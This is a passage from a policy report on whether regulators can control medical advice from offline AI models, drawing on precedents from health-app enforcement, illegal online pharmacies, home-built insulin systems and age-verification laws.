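A ban on medical claims can end demand for an app that does only one thing. Few people would pay for AcneApp if its sellers couldn't mention acne, because the app only displays a coloured screen. A general-purpose model has many other uses, so its developer can leave medicine out of the advertising and lose few users. People will still ask the model about warfarin, since they can learn what it does by trying it or from a friend.

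Tether's "clinical-grade" promise makes MedPsy more exposed to enforcement. The FTC's melanoma settlements required clinical testing on people before the sellers could claim to detect the disease, and Tether would struggle to meet a similar standard with benchmark scores. If Tether dropped the promise, some users might trust the model less, but the reviews of Instant Blood Pressure suggest that others would still use MedPsy for medical decisions.

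The FDA's original argument against WHOOP could apply more widely, because it relied on what the feature did as well as on what the company claimed. But WHOOP's feature produced a blood pressure estimate every day, whereas AI Edge Gallery gives medical advice only when asked. The argument would fit a medical model such as MedPsy better, though the FDA would still need its target to be an established business like WHOOP rather than a volunteer who shares a converted copy.

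Enforcement based on claims also gives developers a reason to say less, because regulators can use a company's published results from medical tests of its model as evidence against it. A company that has never checked how its model handles questions about blood thinners can truthfully say that it makes no medical claims.

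## What did action against illegal online pharmacies achieve?

The FTC and the FDA usually knew whom to contact when they pursued the seller of a health app, but the owners of illegal online pharmacies are harder to find. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, which represents the state boards that license American pharmacies, reports that most of these sites give no physical address and nearly half have registered their domain names anonymously (NABP, 2015). Governments have therefore put pressure on the businesses that illegal pharmacies depend on, including search engines, domain registrars and banks. A volunteer who publishes a medical model under an invented name would be just as hard to find, so a government might try the same approach.

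### How many illegal pharmacies are there?

According to the FDA's consumer guide *BeSafeRx*, roughly 35,000 online pharmacies are active at any time. The guide cites NABP's estimate that only about 5% of them comply with American pharmacy laws and practice standards. Similarly, the US Trade Representative says that 96% of about 35,000 online pharmacies operate illegally, according to *US 'notorious markets' report warns of risks from online pharmacies* (Kurtenbach, 2025).

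NABP gets its percentage by checking websites against its standards. For its *Internet Drug Outlet Report* (2013), staff reviewed 10,533 sites, verified their findings in a second review, and judged 10,181 sites (97%) to be out of compliance. The sites weren't a random sample, and staff looking for illegal pharmacies will tend to find them. But LegitScript, a private company that screens pharmacies for search engines, also found that 96% of active sites fell short of its own standards.

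The *2025-2026 Report of the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy* (2026) gives a higher number, more than 40,000 sites labelled "Not Recommended". This is probably not the number open today, because the list can include pharmacies that have since closed. In 2015, at least, it was a running total of every site that the association's staff had reviewed and found non-compliant.

A site can also break American rules and still sell genuine medicine. *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search* (Chesnes, Dai and Jin, 2014) describes a test in which other researchers bought five popular brand-name drugs from three groups of websites. Pharmacies approved by NABP or LegitScript sold only genuine drugs. Pharmacies approved only by other bodies, such as a Canadian trade association, also sold only genuine drugs, at about half the price. Eight samples from sites with no approval were fake,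 all of them Viagra. The 95% figure therefore overstates how many of these pharmacies are dangerous, since it includes some that sell patients the drugs they need cheaply.

### The Ryan Haight Act

In 2001 Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old Californian, died of an overdose of painkillers he had bought online without seeing a doctor. In 2008 Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act, which bars anyone from supplying controlled drugs, such as opioids, over the internet without a valid prescription. The prescriber must normally have examined the patient in person at least once. There are exceptions for telemedicine, and the government widened them during the Covid pandemic. Online pharmacies that sell controlled drugs must also register with the Drug Enforcement Administration.

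The Act gave prosecutors a clear rule to use against American doctors and pharmacies that approved orders based on an online questionnaire. It does much less about sellers abroad. According to The People's Pharmacy, in a 2017 operation, nine years after Congress passed the Act, the FDA still concentrated on websites that mailed opioids to American customers, often from other countries. The Act also doesn't cover most prescription medicines, including warfarin, because they aren't controlled drugs.

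### Seizing websites and opening parcels

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has coordinated Operation Pangea, a campaign against illegal medicines, every year since 2008. Its *Global crackdown on illicit pharmaceuticals sees USD 15.5 million in seizures* (2026) describes the latest operation, which ran in 90 countries and territories from 10 to 23 March 2026. Police and customs officers seized 6.42 million doses, arrested 269 people and broke up 66 criminal groups. They also disrupted about 5,700 websites, social media pages, channels and automated accounts. A single country's share can be tiny; the Danish Medicines Agency reported six websites to the police, according to its *Operation Pangea XVIII* (2026).

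The number of websites closed each year varies too much to show a trend. GMP Publishing's *Operation PANGEA XIV* reports that the 2021 campaign closed 113,000 websites in a week, and GMP Publishing's *Operation Pangea XVI* gives 1,300 for the 2023 campaign. The first figure is more than three times the FDA's estimate of all active online pharmacies, so it must include many pages that weren't separate businesses.

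Authorities usually seize a website by getting a court or the domain registrar, the company that registered the web address, to take the address away from its owner. During the 2017 operation, the FDA worked with registrars to seize almost 100 addresses and sent warning letters to the operators of most of the sites it had targeted. In one week in 2013, it had shut down 1,677 sites, according to Packaging World's *Online pharmacy crackdown*. A pharmacy that loses its address still has its stock, suppliers and customer list, and it can buy a new address within minutes for a few dollars.

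The number of illegal online pharmacies has hardly changed. NADDI's *The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy finds 200 illegal pharmacies* reports that NABP's estimates of active illegal pharmacies had stayed between 30,000 and 40,000 for ten years. Meanwhile, NABP was finding about 200 more each week, or some 10,000 a year. If many of these were new, roughly as many old ones must have closed, and sellers were replacing sites about as fast as they lost them. These figures don't show whether the total would have grown without the seizures.

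Customs officers can also stop the medicine itself. During the 2017 operation, inspectors picked out about 500 suspicious packages at postal centres in New York, Chicago and Miami. Packaging World's *FDA takes action against illegal meds* reports that they detained 797 parcels in another operation, and that some of the drugs were for depression, high cholesterol, glaucoma and asthma. Officers can't open every parcel, and the FDA may let through a small quantity for personal use if it doesn't seem to pose an unreasonable risk. But stopping a parcel keeps that medicine from its buyer, which seizing a website doesn't do.

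Prosecutors occasionally charge the people behind the trade. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced US charges against two Indian nationals over an alleged international scheme to distribute counterfeit drugs.

### Google's $500 million

In August 2011, Google agreed to forfeit $500 million for showing Americans advertisements from Canadian pharmacies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*, the sum covered Google's revenue from the advertisements and the pharmacies' revenue from American customers. Google had known since 2003 that shipping prescription drugs from Canada to the United States was generally illegal, yet it helped some of the pharmacies improve their advertisements.

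The case began by chance, when a man wanted for an unrelated fraud fled to Mexico and advertised illegal drugs through Google from there. After his arrest he told investigators how he had done it, and they set up undercover websites to see whether Google would accept similar advertisements.

In February 2010, before it settled, Google began accepting American pharmacy advertisements only from sites that NABP had certified. Microsoft and Yahoo followed in June. Pharmacies barred from advertising could still appear in unpaid search results, so Chesnes and colleagues studied whether people clicked on those results instead.

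The study used a research firm's estimates of searches and clicks from September 2008 to September 2012, based on about a million American households. To account for other changes over those years, it compared each pharmacy with health information sites whose traffic had followed a similar pattern before the ban.

The ban's effect depended on a pharmacy's certification. Pharmacies certified only by other bodies had averaged 6,531 paid and 1,823 unpaid clicks a month. They lost all their paid clicks, but a significant rise in unpaid clicks made up for part of the loss. Uncertified pharmacies had no measurable increase in unpaid clicks, and the number receiving any clicks fell from 135 before the ban to 70 after the settlement. Chesnes and colleagues suggest that news of the ban may have made people more wary of uncertified sites, which were also harder to find in the unpaid results.

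The ban seems to have worked best against the riskiest sellers, while many people who wanted cheap drugs from a certified foreign pharmacy found another way to reach one. But the study counted clicks, not purchases, and covered only visits that began with a search, so its data would not include customers who used a saved address.

### Tracing the payments to a few banks

A pharmacy with other ways to find customers doesn't need advertisements, but it still needs to take payments. An earlier study by much of the team behind *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) looked for the weakest point in the business of selling goods through spam email. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam and visited the websites behind them. More than 54,000 pharmacy web addresses belonged to just 30 sales organisations, known as affiliate programmes. A programme supplies the online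 shop, the goods and the payment system, while independent advertisers send it customers in return for a commission, typically 40% of each pharmacy sale.

The researchers then placed test orders with these programmes for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They could trace the payments for 76 orders, which went to only 13 banks. Three of those banks handled payments for the goods advertised in more than 95% of the spam. Far more companies could host a website or register a web address, so the banks looked like the best place to intervene.

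When a customer pays by card, the pharmacy's bank collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa. If the pharmacy disappears, its bank has to cover any refunds. Many banks therefore refuse risky sellers, and others charge them high fees and commonly hold back 10% of their revenue for three to six months. A pharmacy that loses its bank may forfeit that money, in many cases more than $1 million, and spend weeks finding another bank.

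### What happened when sellers lost their accounts

Card networks and brand owners soon tried this. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and tightened its rules for the banks that served them. A drug or software company could now order from an illegal site and complain to the card network. The network would then trace the seller's bank and tell it to act or face a fine.

To follow the results, McCoy and colleagues tried over two years to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 programmes selling pirated software, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days of the complaint.

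A seller's next step depended on what it sold. The table covers accounts that stopped appearing in the test orders, for whatever reason. Its figures are recalculated from the counts that McCoy and colleagues published.

| What happened to the next orders | Pharmacy accounts, no complaint (141) | Pharmacy accounts, complaint (32) | Software accounts, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 13% |
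| Seller used a different bank | 47% | 78% | 50% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

After a complaint, most of the pharmacies moved to another bank, but complaints didn't clearly put them out of business. The share that took no further orders was no higher than among accounts without a complaint. The numbers are small, and some sellers may have refused later orders because they had recognised the researchers as test buyers.

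Sellers of pirated software did much worse than the pharmacies. One large software company complained about every programme it could find and then pursued each new account the programmes opened, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to take them. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for pirated software), and a week later reported that all the programmes had closed. Pharmacies faced less thorough pressure and were larger and more profitable.

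### How the pharmacies adapted

Many pharmacies tried to keep out investigators. Fourteen programmes telephoned customers to check their orders, and some demanded a copy of a driving licence or bank card. One began asking new customers for a prescription, apparently to stop test purchases. The pharmacies also lost real customers because of these checks, and an advertiser for one programme complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

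Other pharmacies made complaints harder to bring by replacing Viagra with sildenafil, the same drug under its generic name, because only the owner of a brand could complain that a site was selling counterfeits of it. Some also disguised their payments. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for medicines, but by the last two months of the study almost 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. Using a false code was riskier for the sellers, since many banks close such accounts as soon as they find out.

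A few programmes turned to Western Union, electronic cheques or cash on delivery. Some software sellers tried Bitcoin, reportedly without success. Cryptocurrencies are much easier to use now than in 2012, so a campaign against card payments might achieve less today.

McCoy and colleagues could show at most that the trade had become more expensive and less reliable. They didn't measure how many people stopped buying illegal medicines or whether anyone's health improved. There is even less evidence that the website seizures had an effect.

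### Weight-loss drugs

US pharmacies could legally make copies of the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide while the originals were in short supply. These compounded versions were often much cheaper. When the shortages ended, the FDA required pharmacies to stop making most of them in the spring of 2025. Presumably, some patients then paid more for the originals, some stopped treatment and some looked for an illegal supplier.

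INTERPOL found many illegal suppliers a year later. Unapproved versions of these drugs, often made in Asia, were on sale online for as little as $10. Some contained sibutramine, a slimming drug that many countries have banned because of its links to heart attacks and strokes. Sellers also offered other injectable substances as "research chemicals", which helps them avoid the rules on medicines. But INTERPOL attributes the trade to high worldwide demand and doesn't separate out Americans who had lost a compounded version, so we can't tell from its findings how many people turned to illegal sellers because of the FDA's decision.

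### Does the same approach work on a free model?

The most effective measures against illegal online pharmacies depended on payments, but MedPsy is free. Visa has no payment to block, and no bank holds sales revenue that Tether could lose. Irfanuruchi's converted copy doesn't bring in any sales either.

A model download is also harder to intercept than a shipment of drugs. A customs officer can find a box of tablets, send it to a laboratory and destroy it, but a download looks much like any other encrypted internet traffic. Someone who buys warfarin from an illegal pharmacy must order more when the tablets run out, which gives the authorities another chance to intervene. Repeat orders can make up 30% of a pharmacy's sales. MedPsy, however, only has to be downloaded once, and the user can then ask it questions for as long as the phone works.

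The closest parallels with language models involve web addresses and search results. Removing a model from a well-known host is like seizing a pharmacy's web address, since other people can put up another copy just as easily. A search engine could stop showing medical models, and this would probably keep many casual users away from them, as the advertising ban did with uncertified pharmacies. People who already knew the name MedPsy would still find it, much as customers found the Canadian pharmacies.

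Pressure on the companies that process payments could still work against local apps that charge money. Health Tracker, the app with the "AI Doctor", sold credits to its users, and the maker of a similar offline app would need an app store or a card company to collect its fees. Cutting off that income would reduce the incentive to make the worst commercial apps, but it would not affect people who share models for free. American officials would have to stay within the limits set by *NRA v. Vullo*, since a medical chatbot has a stronger claim to count as speech than pills do.

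### Control over the medicines themselves

A government that can't control a model's advice may still control what the user needs to follow it. MedPsy might wrongly tell someone to take an antibiotic or double their dose of warfarin, but it can't write a prescription. In the United States, the user has to either get the medicine from a pharmacist, who will ask for a prescription and may question an early refill, or order it from abroad and risk having it seized at the border. Either obstacle gives someone else a chance to catch the mistake, and neither requires the government to know that the person consulted a model.

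Controls on drug sales are imperfect, but they already exist, and they raise fewer free-speech problems because selling a drug is not speech. They also leave people free to ask about medicines. A patient who learns from a model that a drug might help can raise it with a doctor, who can agree or explain why not.

However, they don't help the person with the sore back, who already has warfarin at home and can buy ibuprofen in a supermarket without a pharmacist knowing about the combination. People can also follow much ordinary advice about painkillers, supplements and children's doses of paracetamol without involving a pharmacist.

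Controlling drugs also doesn't help when the mistake is to forgo treatment. A patient wouldn't have to buy anything to follow the "AI Doctor's" advice to rest at home instead of going to hospital. Patients can also stop taking a medicine they need without anyone's permission.

The controls are weakest where illegal medicines are easy to get. INTERPOL reports that criminal groups in Africa sell painkillers, antibiotics and malaria drugs through informal markets, particularly where people have little access to affordable care. Officers in Burkina Faso intercepted 384,000 antibiotic capsules in the 2026 operation. A language model that runs offline on a phone is especially useful in places like these. But the user may be able to buy the recommended medicine from a market stall, with no pharmacist to check the dose and no assurance that the medicine is genuine.

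Bad information and easy supply can also reinforce each other. In 2026 officers seized far more of the antiparasitic drugs ivermectin and fenbendazole because people were promoting them online as cancer treatments. Regulators have approved fenbendazole only for animals. A model that repeated such claims, or worked out a human dose from a dog medicine's label, would make this trade more dangerous. Seizing the drugs would still protect some people who believed the model, and so would a pharmacist or doctor who had the chance to talk them out of taking them.

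## How did regulators treat home-built insulin systems?

Home-built insulin systems are a closer precedent for MedPsy than genetic tests, health apps or online pharmacies, because volunteers write the software and give it away, while the others had sellers who wanted to make money. Since late 2014, people with type 1 diabetes have used it to control their insulin pumps, and thousands let it adjust their dose day and night. The FDA has warned them about the risks and worked with one group on an authorised version, but has said people who build a system only for themselves may not be its highest priority.

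### A sensor, an algorithm and a pump

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it for life. Too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, and too much can lower their blood sugar until they become confused, have a seizure or die. The right amount changes with food, exercise and illness.

Many patients already wore a continuous glucose monitor and an insulin pump. The monitor measures glucose every few minutes. The pump delivers a slow background dose of insulin through a thin tube under the skin, plus larger doses at meals. But the two devices often didn't work together, so a pump could keep delivering insulin while the monitor showed that the wearer's glucose was too low.

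Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand connected a glucose monitor to an older insulin pump in December 2014, according to AJMC's *FDA Issues Warning on Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas*. Their project, OpenAPS, ran a dosing algorithm on a small computer that the user carried. Loop, an iPhone app, followed in 2015, and AndroidAPS brought the OpenAPS algorithm to Android phones.

The diabetes non-profit Tidepool (2018) explains that Loop recalculates the insulin dose every five minutes. To predict the user's glucose, Loop combines the expected rise from food, the expected fall from insulin, the recent trend, and a correction for errors in its recent predictions (Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023, *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop following clearance*). If Loop predicts that glucose will fall too low, it makes the pump reduce or stop the background dose for the next 30 minutes.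 If it predicts that glucose will rise too high, it increases the dose. The user still has to enter meals.

If the phone breaks or gets lost, the pump goes back to its normal programme within 30 minutes. Loop doesn't need an internet connection, though a few users have sensors that do.

### Why users compile the code

Loop isn't available in Apple's App Store because offering it there "would be distribution of a medical device", according to LoopDocs' *Loop FAQs*. Loop's volunteers publish the source code with detailed instructions, and each user compiles it into a phone app. AndroidAPS's *Building AAPS* gives the same reason and tells users that they may build the app for themselves but must not give anyone a copy.

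The idea is that the volunteers publish only text, which has some free-speech protection in the United States, and that the user makes the device. A regulator could reply that complete code with step-by-step instructions is a medical device in kit form. The FDA doesn't seem to have tested that argument in court.

Building Loop takes a few hours. Most users pay Apple $99 a year for a developer account, and some need a $150 radio device called a RileyLink to connect the phone to the pump. Users no longer need to own a Mac, because they can compile the code through an online service in a browser, but they then have to rebuild the app at least every 90 days.

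LoopDocs tells beginners that they need patience more than programming experience. It also mentions companies that supply the app as a service, but doesn't link to them and warns that their legal responsibility is unclear. The legal difference between publishing code and distributing an app depends on the work users do to build the app, which shrinks as building gets easier. That work still helps users, because people who have to read the instructions are more likely to learn how the system can fail.

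### What the FDA said about building and sharing

The FDA (2016) explained its position in a webinar for patients. Courtney Lias, who ran the division responsible for diabetes devices, said she understood why people built these systems. If someone developed an algorithm for themselves and didn't share it, she said, "that might not be the highest priority for us". She said much the same about parents who built a system for a small child.

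Lias was less relaxed about sharing. The FDA had chosen not to act against volunteers whose software only displayed glucose readings on another screen, because the software didn't control anything. But she said the agency "may enforce" its rules once people distribute automated dosing systems, or even information about them, and that the rules could apply to individuals too. AndroidAPS's statement that building a system for yourself is legal is therefore stronger than anything Lias said.

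Her main concern was that an algorithm tuned for one person might be wrong for another. She described a software fault, similar to some the FDA had seen in clinical trials, that made a system lose track of its last dose and repeatedly try to give it again. Staff monitoring the trial participants stopped the faults before anyone was hurt, but a person asleep at home has no staff monitoring them.

Later that year, Lias told diabetes educators that the risk rose as the community grew, according to MDedge's *FDA official*. She also asked who would collect reports of problems and correct the code, tasks that nobody had a legal duty to do.

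### The overdose and the 2019 warning

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients not to use unauthorised diabetes devices, after learning that someone with a home-built system had received an overdose of insulin and needed medical care. AJMC called it the agency's first warning about such systems. The developers of OpenAPS, Loop and AndroidAPS said in a joint statement that the overdose had happened outside the United States and that the patient had recovered. They asked users to report any other overdoses.

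The dosing software may not have been at fault. The patient had also used an unauthorised product that converted an authorised sensor's signal into a glucose value with its own algorithm, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) explains. If that value was too high, the dosing software could have worked as its developers intended and still given too much insulin. The FDA said it didn't know how the malfunction had occurred.

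The FDA accused unnamed manufacturers of illegally marketing devices, but announced no action against the volunteers or their users. It advised patients to talk to their doctors and use only devices it had reviewed. AJMC reported that the agency had so far left the developers alone because they gave their software away. The volunteers still publish Loop's code, which anyone can build.

### How safe are the systems?

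The best evidence comes from the CREATE trial, which Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) report in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 97 people, 48 of them children, to use either a modified version of AndroidAPS or a pump and glucose sensor without automatic dosing. The main measure was time in range, the share of the day a person's glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

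Over 24 weeks, average time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the AndroidAPS group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day, and was similar for children and adults. Nobody in either group had ketoacidosis or severe low blood sugar. Two AndroidAPS users left the trial because of connection problems.

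This is strong evidence that the algorithm controls glucose well, but weaker evidence about rare accidents. Only 44 people used AndroidAPS, so up to 8% of users could have a severe low in six months and a trial of this size might still record none. The researchers also paired the software with one particular pump and sensor, whereas people at home may use old pumps and unusual combinations. (Lewis, who co-founded OpenAPS, was one of the researchers.)

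A larger study, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021), analysed data from 558 new users in the United States, aged 1 to 71, who had set up Loop by themselves. Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. None had confirmed ketoacidosis, but 35 had a total of 51 severe lows, five of which involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. The researchers attributed only one of the 51 to Loop.

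Participants had severe lows at about a tenth of the rate they reported for the three months before they joined. That comparison probably overstates Loop's benefit, because participants reported the earlier episodes from memory, while the researchers asked about new ones every week and checked each report. Some people may also have turned to Loop after an unusually bad few months and would have improved anyway. The rate with Loop was still higher than in studies of commercial systems, although those studies supervised patients more closely and some excluded people with recent severe lows.

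The study had no control group, and the researchers excluded 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, mostly because they had supplied too little data. Tidepool employees also co-wrote the study while the company was preparing to bring a version of Loop to the FDA.

Smaller studies are consistent with this. *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a randomised trial in which 20 adults used AndroidAPS for four weeks, with no safety concerns and results similar to those of commercial systems. In Brazil, *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life of patients* (Ventura, Messias and colleagues, 2026) found an average time in range of 78.5% among 62 AndroidAPS users. People who choose to build a medical device probably manage their diabetes unusually carefully, so surveys like the Brazilian one can't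 show how well the system would work for everyone else.

### How many people use them?

Nobody keeps a register of people who use home-built insulin systems, so estimates of their number are rough. In May 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* counted just over 50 people who had made a system for themselves or their children. Tidepool put the number of people using Loop, one of these systems, at 1,000 to 1,500 in October 2018. By February 2020 it was up to 9,000, according to Lum and colleagues, who relied on orders for the RileyLink, a device used with Loop. That method may overstate the number, since users are advised to buy a spare.

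Healio's *Consensus group* (2021) reports that an international group of experts estimated that more than 10,000 people were using home-built systems of any kind. The number may well have grown since, because the systems have become easier to build, but some users will have switched to commercial ones. Even if the number were several times larger, it would be small compared with the millions of Americans who use glucose monitors and insulin devices, according to the FDA.

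### Tidepool's route to an authorised product

In 2018 Tidepool decided to turn Loop into an authorised app. Tidepool's founder, Howard Look, has a child with type 1 diabetes, and many of its staff used home-built systems. Many patients didn't want to build their own system or buy an old pump on eBay, and many doctors wouldn't recommend something the FDA hadn't reviewed. Tidepool hired Loop's lead developer and the main author of its instructions, and took on the duties that Lias had said nobody held, including handling complaints and reporting injuries.

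The FDA made this easier by changing how it reviewed such systems. It had expected to review the sensor, algorithm and pump together whenever a company changed one of them. DiMe's *Tidepool's Regulatory Journey* describes how the agency consulted Tidepool and others, then created a separate route for each component. Tidepool could therefore apply for the algorithm alone, using data from the Loop study as evidence.

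| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Tidepool announces the project |
| December 2020 | Tidepool applies to the FDA |
| January 2023 | The FDA clears the Tidepool Loop app |
| 2024 | The FDA clears twiist, a commercial system that uses the algorithm |
| July 2025 | twiist becomes available in the United States |

The FDA took 25 months to decide on Tidepool's app, according to the dates in RegDataLab's *510(k) K203689*. Look then told MedTech Dive that the app would soon be in Apple's App Store, but patients couldn't use it without a pump cleared to work with it. Tidepool had announced partnerships with two pump makers, Insulet and Medtronic. DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop* reports that in 2023 Medtronic and Tidepool dropped their joint project and Insulet was putting its resources into its own products. Tidepool still describes the app as "not currently available for use".

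The algorithm reached patients through another company, Sequel Med Tech, which built it into twiist. The FDA cleared twiist in 2024, according to HME News' *Sequel Med Tech’s twiist now available nationwide*. diaTribe's *twiist* dates its general availability to 7 July 2025, almost seven years after Tidepool announced the project. Patients can now get the twiist app from Apple's store with a prescription, but they have to use it with Sequel's pump, while Tidepool had wanted to let them choose their own.

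A developer of medical models could take a similar route, though it would be harder. Tidepool had donors, a ready supply of patient data and a single main measure of success. A company seeking authorisation for MedPsy would have to show that the model gave safe advice about back pain, fevers, drug interactions and much else. The FDA's suggested master files would help with only part of that.

Authorisation also has a drawback for users, because Tidepool needs a new clearance for any significant change to its algorithm, whereas volunteers can change Loop whenever they like. Downey and colleagues expect that the EU would put Tidepool Loop in its highest risk class, and worry that this regulatory complexity will deter other open-source developers from applying.

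### Pumps, phones and feedback

Loop depends on particular insulin pumps that its users can't make, whereas MedPsy needs only a phone with enough memory. The first versions of Loop worked only because certain old Medtronic pumps accepted unsecured radio commands. Volunteers later worked out how to control two kinds of Omnipod, Insulet's tubeless pump. Loop can't control newer Medtronic pumps, the Omnipod 5 or any pump from Tandem. If manufacturers stopped supplying the compatible models, home-built systems would gradually disappear without any action by the FDA.

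Apple has some control over Loop too. In October 2025 the support group Loop and Learn (2025) reminded users to sign Apple's new developer agreement and warned that manual dosing wouldn't work on the latest iPhone software until they updated Loop. Apple could also disrupt an iPhone chat app, but someone who lost that app could open the same model file on a laptop.

Loop's users are also unusually well prepared. In the study by Lum and colleagues, 86% had a university degree or, if they were children, a parent with one, and 70% lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year. They had typically managed diabetes for years and could ask experienced volunteers for help. When users reported more pump faults, the group Loop and Learn (2026) analysed six months of their data and found the increase in every reported version of the iPhone software and the pump-control code. MedPsy's users have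 no comparable group. Anyone can install a chat app in minutes without reading instructions, and many people who ask it about a drug will never have managed a serious illness.

The biggest difference is that Loop's users can see a mistake and correct it. If Loop gives too much insulin, the sensor shows the user's glucose falling, and an alarm can wake them. They can eat some sugar, then correct the settings that caused the error. Researchers used the same readings to measure whether hundreds of people were better off. Someone on warfarin who takes ibuprofen for back pain on a model's advice gets no such reading. They may start to bleed after the pain relief has made the advice seem right.

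Loop is more dangerous than MedPsy in one respect, because it changes the dose of a potentially lethal drug while its user sleeps, whereas a person can ignore MedPsy's advice. An agency that gave low priority to people who let home-built software control their insulin would find it hard to justify pursuing someone for asking a chatbot about painkillers. The precedent is less reassuring for Tether, which offers everyone a finished model file. Loop's volunteers avoid handing out a finished app, and Lias said that sharing would make the FDA more likely to act.

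## Do strict rules push people toward unregulated tools?

People began building their own insulin systems because their pumps and sensors didn't work together. If a government made ChatGPT and similar services refuse medical questions, some users might likewise turn to local models because the official services no longer did what they needed. There is fairly good evidence, though not from medicine, that many people get around blocks, but much less evidence that they end up using something worse.

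### How many people use each kind of tool?

In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness. It based this figure on an analysis of conversations with identifying details removed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gave the same figure on 18 June. Five weeks later, its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gave a figure above 300 million. OpenAI was probably still using its January figure in June, since use is unlikely to have grown by 30% in five weeks.

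These totals cover a lot besides medical advice. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that people also ask ChatGPT to explain medical bills and help them appeal insurance decisions. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) says that one in four of its 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, asks about healthcare each week. That figure presumably leaves out general wellness. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 people in February, found that at most a quarter of US adults use chatbots for medical advice.

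The figures for local models are far smaller. Eleven days after Tether posted MedPsy, QVAC's Hugging Face page showed about 3,500 downloads across all four versions of the model.

Download counts for medical models can overstate or understate how many people use local models for medical advice. They include researchers who only test the model and people who try it once and delete it. They leave out copies that people get from each other or from another site, as well as the many people who ask a general-purpose model about their health.

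Figures for general apps give a better idea of the scale. Google counted 500,000 downloads of AI Edge Gallery in two months, before it put the app in its own store. But many people who install such apps rarely open them. In *PocketPal AI*, the app-tracking site AppGoblin estimates that PocketPal, another app for running local models, has more than 1 million Android installs but only about 194,000 monthly users. The site also estimates that Google's app has 2 million installs and 216,000 monthly users. Even if all 410,000 people asked a medical question, OpenAI would have more than 700 times as many weekly health users. The estimates could be well off, and they don't cover laptops or other apps, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion.

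Nobody seems to have surveyed the public about how many people run local models, or why. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) asked 2,015 American adults about AI in October, but defined an "AI service" as a product like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. SlashData and Mozilla surveyed software developers in May and found that 79% of those adding AI to their apps used open models. That figure is weak evidence about patients, and it doesn't establish local use because a developer can run an open model on a server. PocketPal's makers advertise privacy and ownership, which suggests they think their users want both.

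### What happened when adult websites blocked whole states

The best measurements of displacement come from outside medicine. Since January 2023, 25 American states have required pornography websites to check that visitors are adults, for example by asking for a government ID. In most of those states Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors instead. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. A Pornhub user in Texas could switch to a rival, give up, or use a VPN (virtual private network), which makes internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

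*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in each state that passed an age-verification law with those in a weighted mix of other states whose searches had followed a similar pattern beforehand. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the main site that didn't comply had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. The researchers had registered their method in advance, and the results held when they varied it in thousands of ways. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), also checked that searches for these sites rise and fall with actual visits.

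Each of these percentages measures a search term's change from its own earlier level, so a 48% rise for a smaller site can represent fewer people than a 51% fall for a larger one. The percentages therefore don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to a rival, and Lang and colleagues think total viewing probably fell.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured time spent on sites instead of searches. They used browsing records from about 550,000 phones and computers whose owners had agreed to be tracked by the research firm Comscore. Comscore knew where each owner lived, so a VPN didn't hide the visits. They compared states where Pornhub had shut down with states where it hadn't, and followed the devices for about two months after the shutdowns. The table shows what happened to the time people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites.

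| What happened to the time | Out of 100 hours before the block | Share of the time on sites that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Already on sites that ignored the law | 50 hours | Not applicable |
| Stayed on complying sites, apparently through a VPN | 30 hours | About 60% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 hours | About 20% |
| Stopped | 10 hours | About 20% |

The laws cut total viewing by only about a tenth. Most people who were blocked found a way to keep using the same site. Those who switched went almost entirely to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues also tracked more than 200,000 other adult sites and found no meaningful shift to those outside the top 25. If people who lost ChatGPT behaved the same way, they would try a well-known rival long before they tried MedPsy.

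The study has some important gaps. Brown and colleagues couldn't see whether a VPN was on, so they inferred its use from the time people still spent on blocked sites. Comscore doesn't record private browsing, which many people presumably use for pornography. Computers made up 87% of the devices, and the panel included only adults, although the laws aim to protect children.

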